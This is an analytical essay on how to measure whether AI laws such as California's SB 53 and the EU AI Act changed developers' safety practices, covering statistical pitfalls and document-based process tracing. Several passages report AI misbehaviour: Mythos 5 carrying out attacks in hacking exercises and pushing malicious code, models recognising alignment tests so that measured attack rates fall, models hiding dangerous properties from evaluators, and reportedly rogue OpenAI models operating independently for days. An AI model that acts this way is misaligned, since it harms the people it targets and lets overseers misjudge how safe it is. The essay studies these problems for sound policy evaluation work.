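Fast progress can also make a law look more effective than it is. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) cites earlier research in which scores on safety benchmarks correlated strongly with general capability. Suppose a model gains half a point on a safety benchmark for every point of capability. In a law's first year, covered developers' models gain 20 points of capability, and the law adds 1 point of safety. The safety score rises by 11 points, so a before-and-after estimate of the law's effect would be 11 points instead of 1.

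Subtracting the change at uncovered developers fully corrects for capability gains only if their models improved as fast as those at covered developers. If the uncovered developers' models gained 12 points of capability and their safety scores rose by 6 points as a result, subtracting that from the 11-point rise at covered developers gives an estimate of 5 points, five times the true effect of 1 point.

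Developers speed up at different times. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, nostalgebraist argues that OpenAI's progress on a broad capability index roughly doubled in speed in mid-to-late 2024, and Anthropic's only in late 2025. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, put Anthropic's acceleration since October 2025 at 1.9-fold on a related index, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). California's governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, just before the period of acceleration that METR reported.

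METR thinks AI's help with research probably drove much of this gain, but it has no decisive evidence. nostalgebraist suspects Anthropic was benefiting a year late from the same large-scale reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that had sped up OpenAI's progress. Under either explanation, a safety score that rises with capability would have started to climb faster at Anthropic just as companies learned that SB 53 was coming.

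### Controlling for capability can remove part of the effect

The obvious response is to add capability to the regression:

*safety score = a + b × law + c × capability + error*

The coefficient *b* is then the estimated effect of the law when models of equal capability are compared. This estimate is right if capability grows for reasons unrelated to the law. But a law may delay a release, or lead a company to remove a dangerous skill before release. Capability is then partly a consequence of the law, and holding it constant excludes from *b* any effect the law had by changing capability.

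For example, suppose the harm that a developer's products cause equals half their capability score, minus 3 points if a law requires better testing. Without the law, the developer would sell a model with a capability of 150, causing 75 points of harm. With the law, the developer holds that model back for more tests and keeps selling one with a capability of 140, causing 70 − 3 = 67 points of harm. The law reduces harm by 8 points, but a regression that controls for capability gives an estimate of 3 because it leaves out the 5 points that came from the delay.

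Slower capability growth could even be the purpose of a law. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that developers share a measure of capability as a basis for common safety standards. Anthropic's response, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), describes the idea as a series of limits that a company would not cross until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. The proposal is voluntary, but if a law imposed the same limits, controlling for capability would subtract the very effect legislators wanted.

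Holding capability constant can also bias the comparison. Suppose the law lowers each covered developer's capability by 10 points, and developers that push harder for capability neglect safety. A covered developer that still reaches 140 would have reached 150 without the law, so the regression compares it with an uncovered developer that pushed less hard to reach 140. If the harder push lowers safety by 2 points and the law directly raises it by 3, the law appears to raise safety by only 1 point.

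The measured effect of a law also depends on which capability measure a study uses. Pachocki and Kaplan published their companies' *pretraining loss*, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. It covers only the first stage of training, before reinforcement learning teaches the model to solve problems and act as an assistant. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives their capability scores as 127 and 149. A regression that controlled for loss would treat them as equally capable and might attribute the results of o3's extra training to a law.

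Random error in the capability measure leaves some of the confounding in place. If only 70 percent of the variation in measured capability among models of the same period is real, the regression removes only 70 percent of the drift that capability causes. If that drift is 10 points, the estimated effect of the law still includes 3 points that the law did not produce.

Researchers should therefore decide which effect they want to measure before they choose their controls. In the harm example, the law's full effect is −8, and its effect on models of a given capability is −3. Both are useful, but a researcher who publishes only the second could persuade legislators that a successful law did very little. To estimate the full effect, researchers can control for the capability a developer had before it could have anticipated the law, although this won't account for later capability growth that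 would have happened without the law.

### Fixed tests, matched models and rates

Other remedies change what researchers compare.

| Remedy | What it removes | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Run one fixed set of tests on old and new models | Changes in the questions and scoring | The old models are still available, and the tests measure the same thing in every model |
| Compare old and new models of equal capability | Differences in capability | The measure captures the relevant skills, and only the law changed how safe a model of that capability is |
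| Divide incidents by use | Growth in use | Units of use stay comparable, and the share of incidents recorded stays constant |

When all models take the same tests, differences in their scores come from the models rather than the questions. Those differences could equally be due to a law or to better training. Fixed tests can also favour newer models, whose developers may have trained them on questions that were not yet public when the older models came out. Keeping some questions secret reduces this problem.

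Matching goes further by comparing models of equal capability from before and after the law. Suppose that before a law, models with capability scores of 120 and 140 refuse 60 and 70 percent of dangerous requests. After it, models with scores of 140 and 160 refuse 76 and 86 percent. The average rises by 16 points, but the difference between the two models at 140 is only 6. Those 6 points still include the effect of everything developers learned about safety training in the meantime. The new model at 160 has no older counterpart, so matching leaves out the most capable models, which are the ones SB 53 and the EU's rules on systemic risk target.

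Matching models by capability also depends on measuring capability accurately. METR's *time horizon* measures a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete, based on how long they take people. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the horizons to allow for uncertainty about those human times. A systematic error as large as the variation between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting failed human attempts would raise them by 28 to 47 percent. But the horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version. Estimates of how fast capability grows may therefore be much more reliable than a claim that two particular models are equally capable, at least when their horizons come from different human data.

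Measuring incidents per task solves the problem of the 200 incidents, since 200 in 400 million tasks is half the earlier rate. But tasks are changing too. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under 10 minutes a year earlier. If tasks become three times as long at the same risk per minute, the risk per task roughly triples. If a law halved the risk per minute over the same period, the risk per task would still rise by about half, and the law would seem to have increased it.

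Public data on use are also crude. Bengio and colleagues estimate that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems each week, but a person who starts to run ten agents at once still counts as one user. A law might also change how people use AI. If it drove the riskiest customers away, the rate would fall without any improvement in the models, and a researcher would have to decide whether to count that as a success.

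### When a test stops measuring the same thing

The same questions can become less informative as models improve. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. One general reason is saturation, where models get nearly everything right and have little room to score higher.

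Saturation can reverse the sign of a difference-in-differences estimate. Suppose a covered developer starts with a safety score of 96 and an uncovered one with 60, and both then halve their failures. The covered developer rises to 98 and the uncovered one to 80, so the estimate is 2 − 20 = −18 points, even though both reduced failures by the same proportion. Comparing the percentage reduction in failures avoids this error, but it can't help once both developers score 100.

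Test conditions matter too. Gringras scored 60,112 responses from six leading models on four benchmarks, which covered social bias, truthfulness, needless refusals and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each model answered directly and through three *scaffolds*, software that lets a model plan, use tools or divide up its work.

In a separate experiment, Gringras replaced multiple-choice questions with open-ended versions of the same items. Measured safety rose by 4.8 percentage points on bias and 19.6 on sycophancy. The two formats also used different scoring methods, so these gaps combine the effects of format and scoring. If evaluators switched to open-ended questions in the year a law began, the resulting change in scores could easily exceed the law's effect.

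One scaffold, called map-reduce, splits a question into parts, gives them to separate copies of the model and combines their answers. It lowered measured safety by 7.3 points on average, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 6.4 to 8.1. The other two scaffolds had average effects within 2 points of zero. Map-reduce often dropped the answer options when it split up a multiple-choice question, so it also partly changed the question.

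A change of scaffold may not cancel out even if evaluators apply it to every model. On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Anthropic's Opus 4.6 score by 16.8 points and raised Meta's Llama 4 score by 18.8. In a difference-in-differences comparison of the two developers, the switch alone would create a gap of 35.6 points. Gringras used Opus 4.6 to build much of the testing software, so another team should repeat the work, but the map-reduce result held up without that model. The benchmarks cover everyday safety, and tests for catastrophic risks might be more or less sensitive to testing conditions.

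Asking a model about its behaviour can suggest an improvement that does not appear in its actions. In reconstructions of the July incident, Järviniemi and colleagues added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the target was a real person unconnected with the exercise. When asked, Mythos 5 increasingly answered that an attack would do real harm, but it still carried on with the attack in every run.

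### Models that recognise tests

Newer models also increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. Girit, Hariharan and Shor (2026), in *Measuring alignment eval tells*, had AI investigators explore 19 tests of alignment, which check whether a model behaves as intended, and 36 tests of capability. Recent models were increasingly able to distinguish the two, often because the environment looked fake or the task looked like a trap. A measured rate of bad behaviour then mixes two rates:

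*measured rate = (1 − r) × rate when unrecognised + r × rate when recognised*

Here *r* is the share of runs in which the model recognises the test. If a model attacks in 60 percent of runs where it doesn't recognise the test and never in runs where it does, a rise in *r* from 2 to 98 percent cuts the measured attack rate from 59 to 1 percent. The model's behaviour outside tests would not have changed.

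Those numbers are invented, but the fall from Mythos 5's 60 percent to 1 percent or less in Anthropic's later models might have such an explanation. In only 2 percent of runs, Mythos 5 considered in its written reasoning that it might be in an alignment test. The later models considered this much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot confidently attribute the fall to better alignment. Anthropic and the institute disagree about how much of it is due to improved training, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). A study of a law would have to consider the law as a third possible cause, when experts with access to the transcripts have not settled the dispute over the first two.

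Correcting for recognition is difficult because nobody can observe it directly. When the institute asked Mythos 5 afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified it as an alignment test 45 percent of the time, far more often than its reasoning had suggested. Recognition can also make a model look worse than it is. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89 percent of runs that its tool results were fabricated, and it might attack less if it believed the targets were real.

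Seth and Sankarapu (2026) point out in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that a model that hides a dangerous property during a test leaves the same record as a model without it. They recommend examining what happens inside the model, and cite experiments in which simple classifiers used a model's internal activity to detect 95 to 99 percent of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1 percent of the others. Outside evaluators rarely get the access this requires, so the method is not yet a practical way to compare developers before and after a law.

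### A trend that broke in February 2026

If researchers can't fully adjust for capability, they might assume that it keeps growing at its old pace and attribute any departure from the trend to the law. That assumption can be badly wrong, as OpenAI's pretraining loss shows. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, METR, 2026) examined 13 models that OpenAI had tested on the same held-out set of its own code. The logarithm of perplexity, a form of the loss in which lower is better, fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until a break in February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

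SB 53 took effect on 1 January. A researcher who extended the old trend for ten months from the break would have expected a fall of about 0.02, compared with 0.13 on the new trend. Using an interrupted time series, the researcher would attribute most of the difference to SB 53, even though the law covers safety frameworks and transparency reports and has no obvious way of making a model better at predicting code. A safety indicator that depends on capability could have changed trend at the same time for the same reason, and the law would have seemed a plausible cause of that change.

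The break may be partly an artefact of measurement. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that the set of held-out code is small, that OpenAI changed how its models divide text into units, and that the researcher Toby Ord worries about the shape of the curve. The blog doubts, however, that measurement explains the break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two broader capability indices show no matching break. METR's tentative explanation for the mismatch is that models differ in how much they gain from producing longer output.

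Results for the earlier acceleration in 2024 also varied by measure. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that a single straight line best fit a fourth metric, based on machine-learning puzzles with only five attempts and no outside tools, while the others sped up. A researcher can find a break or a steady trend in the same period depending on the measure, and that choice changes the estimated effect of a law.

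### How far may trends diverge before the conclusion fails?

Researchers can calculate how far covered and uncovered developers would have to depart from parallel trends to overturn a result, rather than assume that the trends would have been parallel without the law. *A More Credible Approach to Parallel Trends* (Rambachan and Roth, 2022) provides a method for this.

The estimate is wrong by the difference in trends after the law. Nobody can observe this difference, but researchers can see how far the groups diverged before the law. Rambachan and Roth therefore limit the unknown difference to a multiple, written M̄ ("M-bar"), of the largest earlier divergence:

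*size of the difference in trends ≤ M̄ × largest divergence before the law*

Suppose that in the three years before the law, covered developers gained 1 point on uncovered ones, then lost 2, then gained 1. The largest yearly divergence was 2 points. In the law's first year, covered developers gain 5. If M̄ is 1, up to 2 points of divergence could have occurred without the law, so the law's effect lies between 5 − 2 = 3 and 5 + 2 = 7 points. If M̄ is 2, it lies between 1 and 9. The *breakdown value* is 2.5, where the range reaches zero and we can no longer say that the law helped.

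Sampling error lowers the breakdown value. With a standard error of 1 point, the estimate could be about 2 points too high by chance, which leaves room for only 3 points of divergence and a breakdown value of 1.5. The full method also allows for error in measuring the earlier divergences, and *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022) explains that the resulting intervals tend to be wider when those measurements are uncertain. Divergence can also accumulate over time. With M̄ at 1, the groups could drift 2 points apart in the law's first year and another 2 in its second.

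*How Far Can Parallel Trends Bend Before DiD Breaks?* (Mendez, 2026) applies the method to the expansion of Medicaid, the US health insurance programme for people on low incomes. The estimated effect on insurance coverage is 6.18 percentage points. The conclusion breaks down at an M̄ between 1.5 and 2, so it holds even if the states diverged somewhat more after the expansion than they ever had before.

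The AI Safety Index gives a much weaker result for SB 53. For the seven developers graded in all three of its latest editions, the estimated effect was +0.31 grade points from Winter 2025 to Summer 2026. Between the two 2025 editions, before the law applied, the American developers had lost 0.47 points relative to the Chinese ones. The breakdown value is 0.31 ÷ 0.47, or about 0.7. With M̄ at 1, the effect could be anywhere from about −0.2 to +0.8, before allowing for sampling error.

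A reasonable value of M̄ for AI depends on how much one group's progress could accelerate. Suppose one group was pulling ahead because its models were improving faster, and then only that group accelerated. If its rate of improvement doubled, the gap would grow at least twice as fast as before. With a sevenfold acceleration, like the one in OpenAI's loss, the gap would grow at least seven times as fast. In the example with an estimate of 5 points, an M̄ of 7 allows for an effect anywhere between −9 and +19. Rambachan and Roth also offer a version that limits how sharply the difference in trends can change slope, but a sudden acceleration at one developer would violate that limit.

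Early preparation for a law complicates the calculation, because some of the divergence between groups before the law may already be an effect of it. Fenaroli (2026), in *A Joint Analysis of Sensitivity to Anticipation and Parallel Trends Violations*, derives bounds that allow for both early preparation and groups that were already on different paths. Allowing for some early preparation can narrow the range of possible effects, because the divergence it causes is not evidence that the groups were on different paths.

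The multiple can also give false reassurance. *Trading Scope for Credibility in Difference-in-Differences* (2026) warns that if the earlier data are uninformative, the measured divergence may be small even though the later divergence is large. Two developers whose models are too weak to carry out a cyberattack will both score 0 percent year after year. The largest divergence between them is zero, and so is any multiple of it, but their scores may diverge sharply once the models become capable enough.

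Researchers can avoid this by basing a fixed limit on other evidence, such as how much a single release has changed the score before. On the institute's hacking exercises, the attack rate rose by 52 points from Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5. A researcher who allowed for a divergence of that size could conclude that a law had reduced attacks only if the estimated reduction exceeded 52 points.

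## Can documents and company decisions show that a law was the cause?

Safety scores can move by 50 points between one model and the next, so even careful statistics may not reveal what a law did. Researchers can also use what social scientists call process tracing, which means following a single decision inside a company and asking who made it, when and why. This method needs no comparison group, so it suits laws that bind only a handful of developers.

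In process tracing, researchers first set out the steps by which a law could have caused a change. If SB 53 led a company to test its models more thoroughly, someone there must have read the law, noticed that existing tests fell short, obtained staff or computing time, and run the extra tests. Each step would leave traces, such as emails, budgets and test logs. Researchers then look for traces that should exist if the law caused the change and would be unlikely otherwise.

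### Evidence that refutes and evidence that nearly proves

Suppose a company adds a test for hacking skills, and a researcher claims that SB 53 was the reason. If dated records show that the company decided on the test in 2024, before a legislator had introduced SB 53, the claim is false. If the company decided in November 2025, the claim could be true, but the company could also have had other reasons. Political scientists call this kind of check a *hoop test*, which means that a claim must pass it to remain plausible, but passing doesn't prove the claim.

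A *smoking-gun test* has the opposite strengths. A memo from November 2025 in which a manager orders the new test "because SB 53 requires it" would nearly prove the claim, since few managers would write that for any other reason. If researchers find no such memo, they learn little, because the managers may have made the decision in a meeting.

Bayes' rule puts both tests on one scale:

*odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance if it is false)*

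The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. In a hoop test, the evidence is almost certain to appear if the claim is true, so not finding it greatly weakens the claim. In a smoking-gun test, the evidence is almost impossible if the claim is false, so finding it makes the ratio very large.

### Anthropic's compliance framework

Anthropic became the first major AI company to set out how it would comply with SB 53 when it published its Frontier Compliance Framework, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Zhu points out that the framework's clause on publishing and justifying changes within 30 days closely follows the law's wording.

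Suppose a researcher starts with even odds that SB 53 caused Anthropic to write this document. If it did, the chance of finding such a clause might be 80 percent. If Anthropic would have written the document anyway, the chance might be 2 percent, because 30 days is an arbitrary period and the EU's Code sets a different one. The likelihood ratio is 80 ÷ 2 = 40, so finding the clause raises the odds from 1:1 to 40:1, a probability of about 98 percent. These likelihoods are rough guesses, but using 10 percent instead of 2 would still give a probability of about 89 percent.

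Now suppose the researcher starts with a 20 percent probability that SB 53 changed how Anthropic tests its models, then finds the law's wording in a company compliance document. A company would copy that wording whether or not it also changed its tests, so the chance of finding it might be 80 percent if the law changed the tests and 75 percent if it didn't. The ratio of those chances is only 1.07, which raises the probability from 20 to 21 percent.

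Anthropic also states that the framework serves to comply with SB 53 and other rules. The same lawyers may well have approved both this statement and the clause, so once we know about one, the other is hardly a surprise. Multiplying the two ratios as if the statement were separate evidence would therefore be a mistake.

Other evidence suggests that much of the framework's content came from Anthropic's earlier practice. The company describes the framework as an evolution of what it had done for years, and the document's list of changes fits that account. On 24 July 2026 Anthropic revised the framework's danger threshold for models that automate AI research, to match an 8 July version of its voluntary policy. If the content came from legal duties, we would expect the compliance document to change first or at the same time. Outsiders can't check the earlier history because Anthropic has withdrawn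 the three previous versions from its website.

A general resemblance between a company's framework and a law is weak evidence that the law shaped the framework. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank comparison of AI laws, says that the state approaches that passed were modest and mirrored what companies already did. A match on details that legislators invented is stronger evidence. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, applies the term "loss of control" to any autonomous conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk lists the same four crimes, and a company thinking about rogue AI on its own would be very unlikely to choose exactly that list.

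Such details can separate the effects of two laws. Anthropic and OpenAI both cover harmful manipulation in their compliance frameworks. The EU lists harmful manipulation as a systemic risk, but SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk does not include it, so the EU obligations are the more likely reason the companies cover it.

Legal wording can also reach a company indirectly. METR (2025) published a free template for safety frameworks that draws mainly on the EU's Code. A small developer that fills in the template will appear to have studied the Code closely, even if nobody there has read it.

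### Updates as the deadlines neared

The Future of Life Institute observed framework updates whose timing fits the claim that American and European deadlines prompted them, so the claim passes a hoop test. But developers also revise their frameworks when they build more capable models. If a developer had a 90 percent chance of updating in those months with a deadline and a 60 percent chance without one, an update would have a likelihood ratio of only 1.5.

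The institute also judged that the frameworks had "weak teeth", since they sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or clear rules on who decides. In one revision, xAI moved its framework closer to a law's language while promising less. It used to require that a model be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty, before release. On 30 June 2026, five weeks before the EU could impose fines, xAI replaced this limit with a general promise to apply "systemic risk acceptance criteria" to each risk.

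"Systemic risk" is the EU's term, so the AI Act plausibly influenced the new sentence. A researcher who measured the Act's influence by counting such terms would record the revision as progress, even though it removed a number that outsiders could check. xAI may still apply the old limit internally, in which case the revision doesn't reflect a change in practice.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

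To learn what companies do in practice, researchers have to look at decisions about particular models. The best-documented case under SB 53 is the release of GPT-5.3-Codex. The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released the model.

The two sides disagree about whether OpenAI's main safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, required special safeguards for the model's internal use. OpenAI conceded in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) that the framework's wording "could give the impression" that a "High" cybersecurity rating alone was enough to require them. It said future versions would make clearer that long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods, is also necessary. It had given the model the High rating only as a precaution.

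The Midas Project replied that OpenAI should have clarified the rule before the release. It also argued that OpenAI couldn't prove the model lacked such autonomy, because a less advanced predecessor had led global benchmarks for autonomous work. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, said the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. OpenAI told Nolan that neither its tests nor its internal experts had found long-range autonomy.

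The system card has evidence for both sides. OpenAI admitted that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes. US government testers saw the model still making progress on hacking tasks after tens of hours of analysis. OpenAI monitored its internal use of the model only after the fact and acknowledged that this would not be adequate for a formal report on its safeguards. Yet it said the monitoring suggested that the model had little tendency to misbehave, and it had no evidence that the model could work independently long enough to carry out serious sabotage.

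California's Attorney General would not confirm or deny an investigation. No ruling or penalty over the release appears to have become public by early December 2026. The Attorney General's November lawsuit against OpenAI is about the intrusion into Hugging Face.

That intrusion revived the dispute. In July, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the Midas Project's founder considered long-range autonomy proven, because the models had reportedly operated independently for days. If so, the safeguards would be due even on OpenAI's own reading. Several experts also thought the models had reached the "Critical" level, at which OpenAI had promised to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards. The founder noted that the definition of Critical was open to argument because it requires a model to exploit unknown flaws "of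 all severity levels". OpenAI didn't answer Nolan's questions about the Critical level, but promised a technical report after a review.

By July the legal position had also changed. In February the Midas Project had treated the Preparedness Framework as binding under SB 53. On 28 May, OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework, which it names as its framework under SB 53, to explain how its practices match new legal requirements. The new document does not contain the disputed rule on safeguards or a comparably explicit promise to halt development. OpenAI says it still follows the Preparedness Framework, but Nolan now described that policy as voluntary.

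Public evidence doesn't show whether the accusation led OpenAI to put its legal promises in a separate document. The document came after the accusation, and a company that feared lawsuits would have a motive to do this. But OpenAI wrote the document for both laws, and the EU was about to gain the power to impose fines, which could also have prompted it. Anthropic had already separated its legal framework from its voluntary policy before the accusation, so a company can evidently do this without such an accusation. Correspondence between OpenAI's managers and lawyers might show the reason, but nobody outside the company has seen it.

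The date OpenAI began its monitoring is more informative. According to the system card, the company started monitoring internal use five months before the release, around early September 2025. Governor Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September, so the claim that the signing caused OpenAI to start monitoring fails a hoop test. OpenAI may have acted in anticipation of the law, but it describes the monitoring as an extension of work on detecting deception before GPT-5, which it released in August.

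SB 53 more plausibly influenced OpenAI's explanation of its framework, because a company that could face penalties for breaking its own framework has a good reason to explain an ambiguous rule. But OpenAI might have explained it anyway to protect its reputation, so the explanation is far from conclusive evidence that the law was the cause.

### Mentions of the AI Act on Hugging Face

Researchers can search for small traces across many developers instead of following one decision closely. For example, Mojica-Hanke and colleagues looked for mentions of the AI Act on Hugging Face by searching cards (the pages that describe a model, dataset or application), discussions, and the titles and messages of *commits* (recorded changes to a repository).

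They searched for the AI Act's name, abbreviation and official number. Two coders sorted the more than 3,300 matches by hand and initially agreed on 96 percent of them. Over half were false matches or not in English, often because "AIA" resembles the language code for Arosi. The table shows where the remaining mentions appeared.

| Source | Genuine mentions | Share of all records | Statements about compliance or responsibility |
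|---|---|---|---|
| Cards | 1,394 | 0.033% | About 1,130 |
| Discussions | 41 | 0.004% | 16 |
| Commits | 132 | 0.0002% | 63 |

In a typical statement of a sentence or two, a model's owner declares that the model complies with the Act or reminds European users that they must comply. Most other mentions concern explanations of the Act or tools for checking compliance. Nine cards claimed that the Act, or part of it, did not apply. One of these relied on the figure of 10^23 training operations as if it were in the Act, although it comes from non-binding guidance. Fifteen discussions alleged violations, but a single user started ten of them, and other users reported that person as spam in three.

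One discussion comes close to proving that a law caused a company's decision. The owners of Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1, two image generators, announced that they had retired both models, partly to get ahead of the AI Act's requirements. They also wanted to tidy up their range of models, so the Act may only have sped up the decision. A count of compliance statements would miss this kind of effect, because a developer that retires a model no longer needs to document it.

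The rarity of mentions is weak evidence of how many developers the Act influenced. Suppose 5 percent of developers who improve their documentation because of the Act mention it, and 1 percent of other developers do too, for example in a disclaimer. If a researcher thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the Act influenced a particular developer, finding a mention raises that estimate to 56 percent. Finding none lowers it only to 19 percent, because most developers in both groups never mention the Act.

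The shares in the table are also not compliance rates, because many repositories on the platform have no duties under the Act. Mojica-Hanke and her co-authors left out repositories that require permission to enter, and some owners may have restricted access because of the Act. The study describes a single point in time, so it can't show whether mentions became more common after the duties began.

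The researchers contrast the scarcity of mentions with the GDPR, for which public reporting of compliance is common.

Researchers could learn more by searching for what the Act requires than by searching for its name. For example, a developer would be unlikely to use the headings of the EU's template for training-data summaries by coincidence. Commits are dated, so researchers could check whether summaries with these headings became more common after August 2025, when the duty began, or only after the Commission's letters a year later.

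### Reasons to credit or blame a law

A company's explanation of its own behaviour is evidence, but companies have motives for what they say. Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 three weeks before Newsom signed it, and later called for a similar federal law. This gives it a reason to describe SB 53 as useful. It also has a reason to stress that it was careful before the law, which would make the law's effect look smaller. Other companies may find it convenient to blame a law for an unpopular decision. Microsoft, for example, cited regulatory obligations when it made its framework discussions less frequent, although the EU's rules would have let it keep the stricter schedule.

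Statements that go against a company's interests deserve more weight. OpenAI lobbied against SB 53, so if it admitted that the law had exposed a gap in its testing, that would be more convincing than the same admission from Anthropic.

Researchers can also compare a company's claims with later events. In December 2025, Anthropic wrote that SB 53 ensured that developers couldn't quietly abandon transparency practices. Two months later it revised its voluntary policy, and Zhu found that Anthropic's account of the revision omitted 27 of the 86 material changes. SB 53 may not require Anthropic to explain changes to that policy, in which case the law doesn't prevent quiet changes to the document that contains the company's more ambitious promises.

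Researchers who read only documents that mention a law are likely to overestimate its influence. They can reduce this bias by writing down in advance what evidence they would expect to find if the law caused the change, and what they would expect under rival explanations such as customer demand or a recent incident, then searching equally hard for all of it.

### Records that would settle more

The most useful records are internal ones that people wrote when they made the decision, before anyone asked them to explain it.

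| Record | Evidence that the law was a cause | Evidence that it was not |
|---|---|---|
| Dated test plans | A new test appears after the law passes, with a note that the law requires it | The same test is already in a plan from before the bill |
| Staffing and budgets | Managers approve more testers, citing the law, and the total number of safety staff grows | The company gives existing staff new job titles |
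| Release decisions | Managers postpone a launch because a legally required assessment is unfinished | A technical fault had already delayed the launch |

These records are most convincing together. A test plan shows only what a company intended, and a larger budget shows only that it spent more. Test logs would show whether staff ran the tests, and the release decision would show whether the results affected the launch. If a company planned and ran five new tests but launched the model on the original date with the same safeguards, the law may have changed its testing without making that model any safer.

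Even complete records might not mention the law. Suppose a safety team asks for ten more testers in 2024 and managers refuse. In November 2025 the team resubmits the request with the same technical arguments, and managers approve it. The managers may cite only those arguments in the approval, although SB 53 changed their minds. A researcher who saw only the approval would conclude that the law had played no part. The rejected request from 2024 would show that the technical arguments had not been enough on their own. Interviews with the managers could then help establish whether the law, a recent incident or a larger budget led them to approve the second request.

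## How could laws be written and enforced so that their effects can be measured?

Much of the evidence on whether a law changed a company's decisions is in files that researchers can't see. Legislators can make some of those files available, and regulators can create comparisons that would not otherwise exist. California's legislators wrote SB 53 partly to produce evidence. The Carnegie Endowment's report *Trust but Verify* describes the dilemma behind the law. Governments that regulate AI early may lock in rules that don't work, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious risks. SB 53 lets companies design their own safeguards but requires them to disclose information that can guide later laws.

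Evidence about the risks of AI doesn't necessarily show the effects of a law. An incident report can show that a model deceived its developer, but not how often this would have happened without SB 53.

### What the official reports will contain

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires the Office of Emergency Services to report incident totals and the Attorney General to report on whistleblower complaints, both yearly from 2027 and in anonymised form. Both reports must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety. The state may share the underlying documents with the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but they are exempt from California's public records law, so outside researchers have no right to see them.

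Even the totals will be hard to compare from year to year, because the Office counts the incidents it has reviewed since its last report, not those that happened in that period. If six incidents happen in each of two years, and the Office reviews two of them before its first report and the other ten before its second, it will report 2 incidents and then 10.

Incidents could also disappear from the count. The Office can let developers comply by following an equivalent federal reporting rule, even if that rule doesn't require them to report to California. If five developers each have two incidents a year and two of them switch to the federal rule, California's total could fall from 10 to 6 without any improvement in safety.

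The Office could make its report more useful, without naming anyone, by publishing how many incidents occurred in each quarter, how many fell under each clause of the definition, and how many involved internal use of a model. It would have this information because its reporting form must ask for the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use. With only a handful of covered developers, however, even these details might reveal a company's identity.

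Two other provisions could help researchers. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of covered developers, and must consider whether outsiders can verify who is covered. A verifiable definition would make it much easier to sort developers into covered and uncovered groups. Developers that redact a published document must also keep the redacted information for five years, so an evaluator in 2030 could use material from 2026 if a later law granted access to it.

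The EU has planned formal reviews of the AI Act, but they are not designed to estimate its effects. Article 112, as adopted in 2024, requires the Commission to evaluate the AI Office by August 2028 and the whole Act by August 2029, then every four years. The topics listed for the general review include the resources of national authorities, penalties, technical standards and the number of new companies. None of these is a safety indicator for general-purpose models. The Commission could add such indicators, but by August 2029 the duties for these models will have applied for four years, and it will be too late to collect a baseline.

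### Choosing whom to inspect by lot

The strongest available design applies the same legal duty to everyone and varies enforcement at random. If a lottery decides which companies an agency inspects, those companies will not be systematically more careful, larger or more worried about their reputation than the rest. Any later difference between the groups must come from the inspections or from chance, and researchers can calculate how likely chance alone would be to produce a difference that large.

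From 1996 to 2006, California's workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, randomly selected some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) paired each of 409 selected workplaces with a similar one in the same industry and region that the agency had not selected. Relative to the comparison group, injuries at the selected workplaces fell by 9.4 percent and the cost of injuries fell by 26 percent.

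Levine (2012) presented the study to Congress and said that the fall in injuries seemed to last at least five years, the longest period the researchers examined. They found no sign that inspections led to job losses or business closures. The estimated effect on sales was close to zero, but its 95 percent confidence interval ran from −8.4 to +8.8 percent, so a moderate loss of sales remains possible.

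Levine and his colleagues measured injuries with workers' compensation claims rather than companies' own injury logs, because inspections don't change the incentives to file claims. Inspectors often find the logs incomplete and order companies to improve them, so recorded injuries can rise even as the workplace becomes safer. After federal inspectors imposed multimillion-dollar fines for poor records in the late 1980s, the injury rates that very large factories reported more than doubled. A study of AI audits should likewise avoid relying on incidents that developers report themselves, since an audit may lead a company to report more of them.

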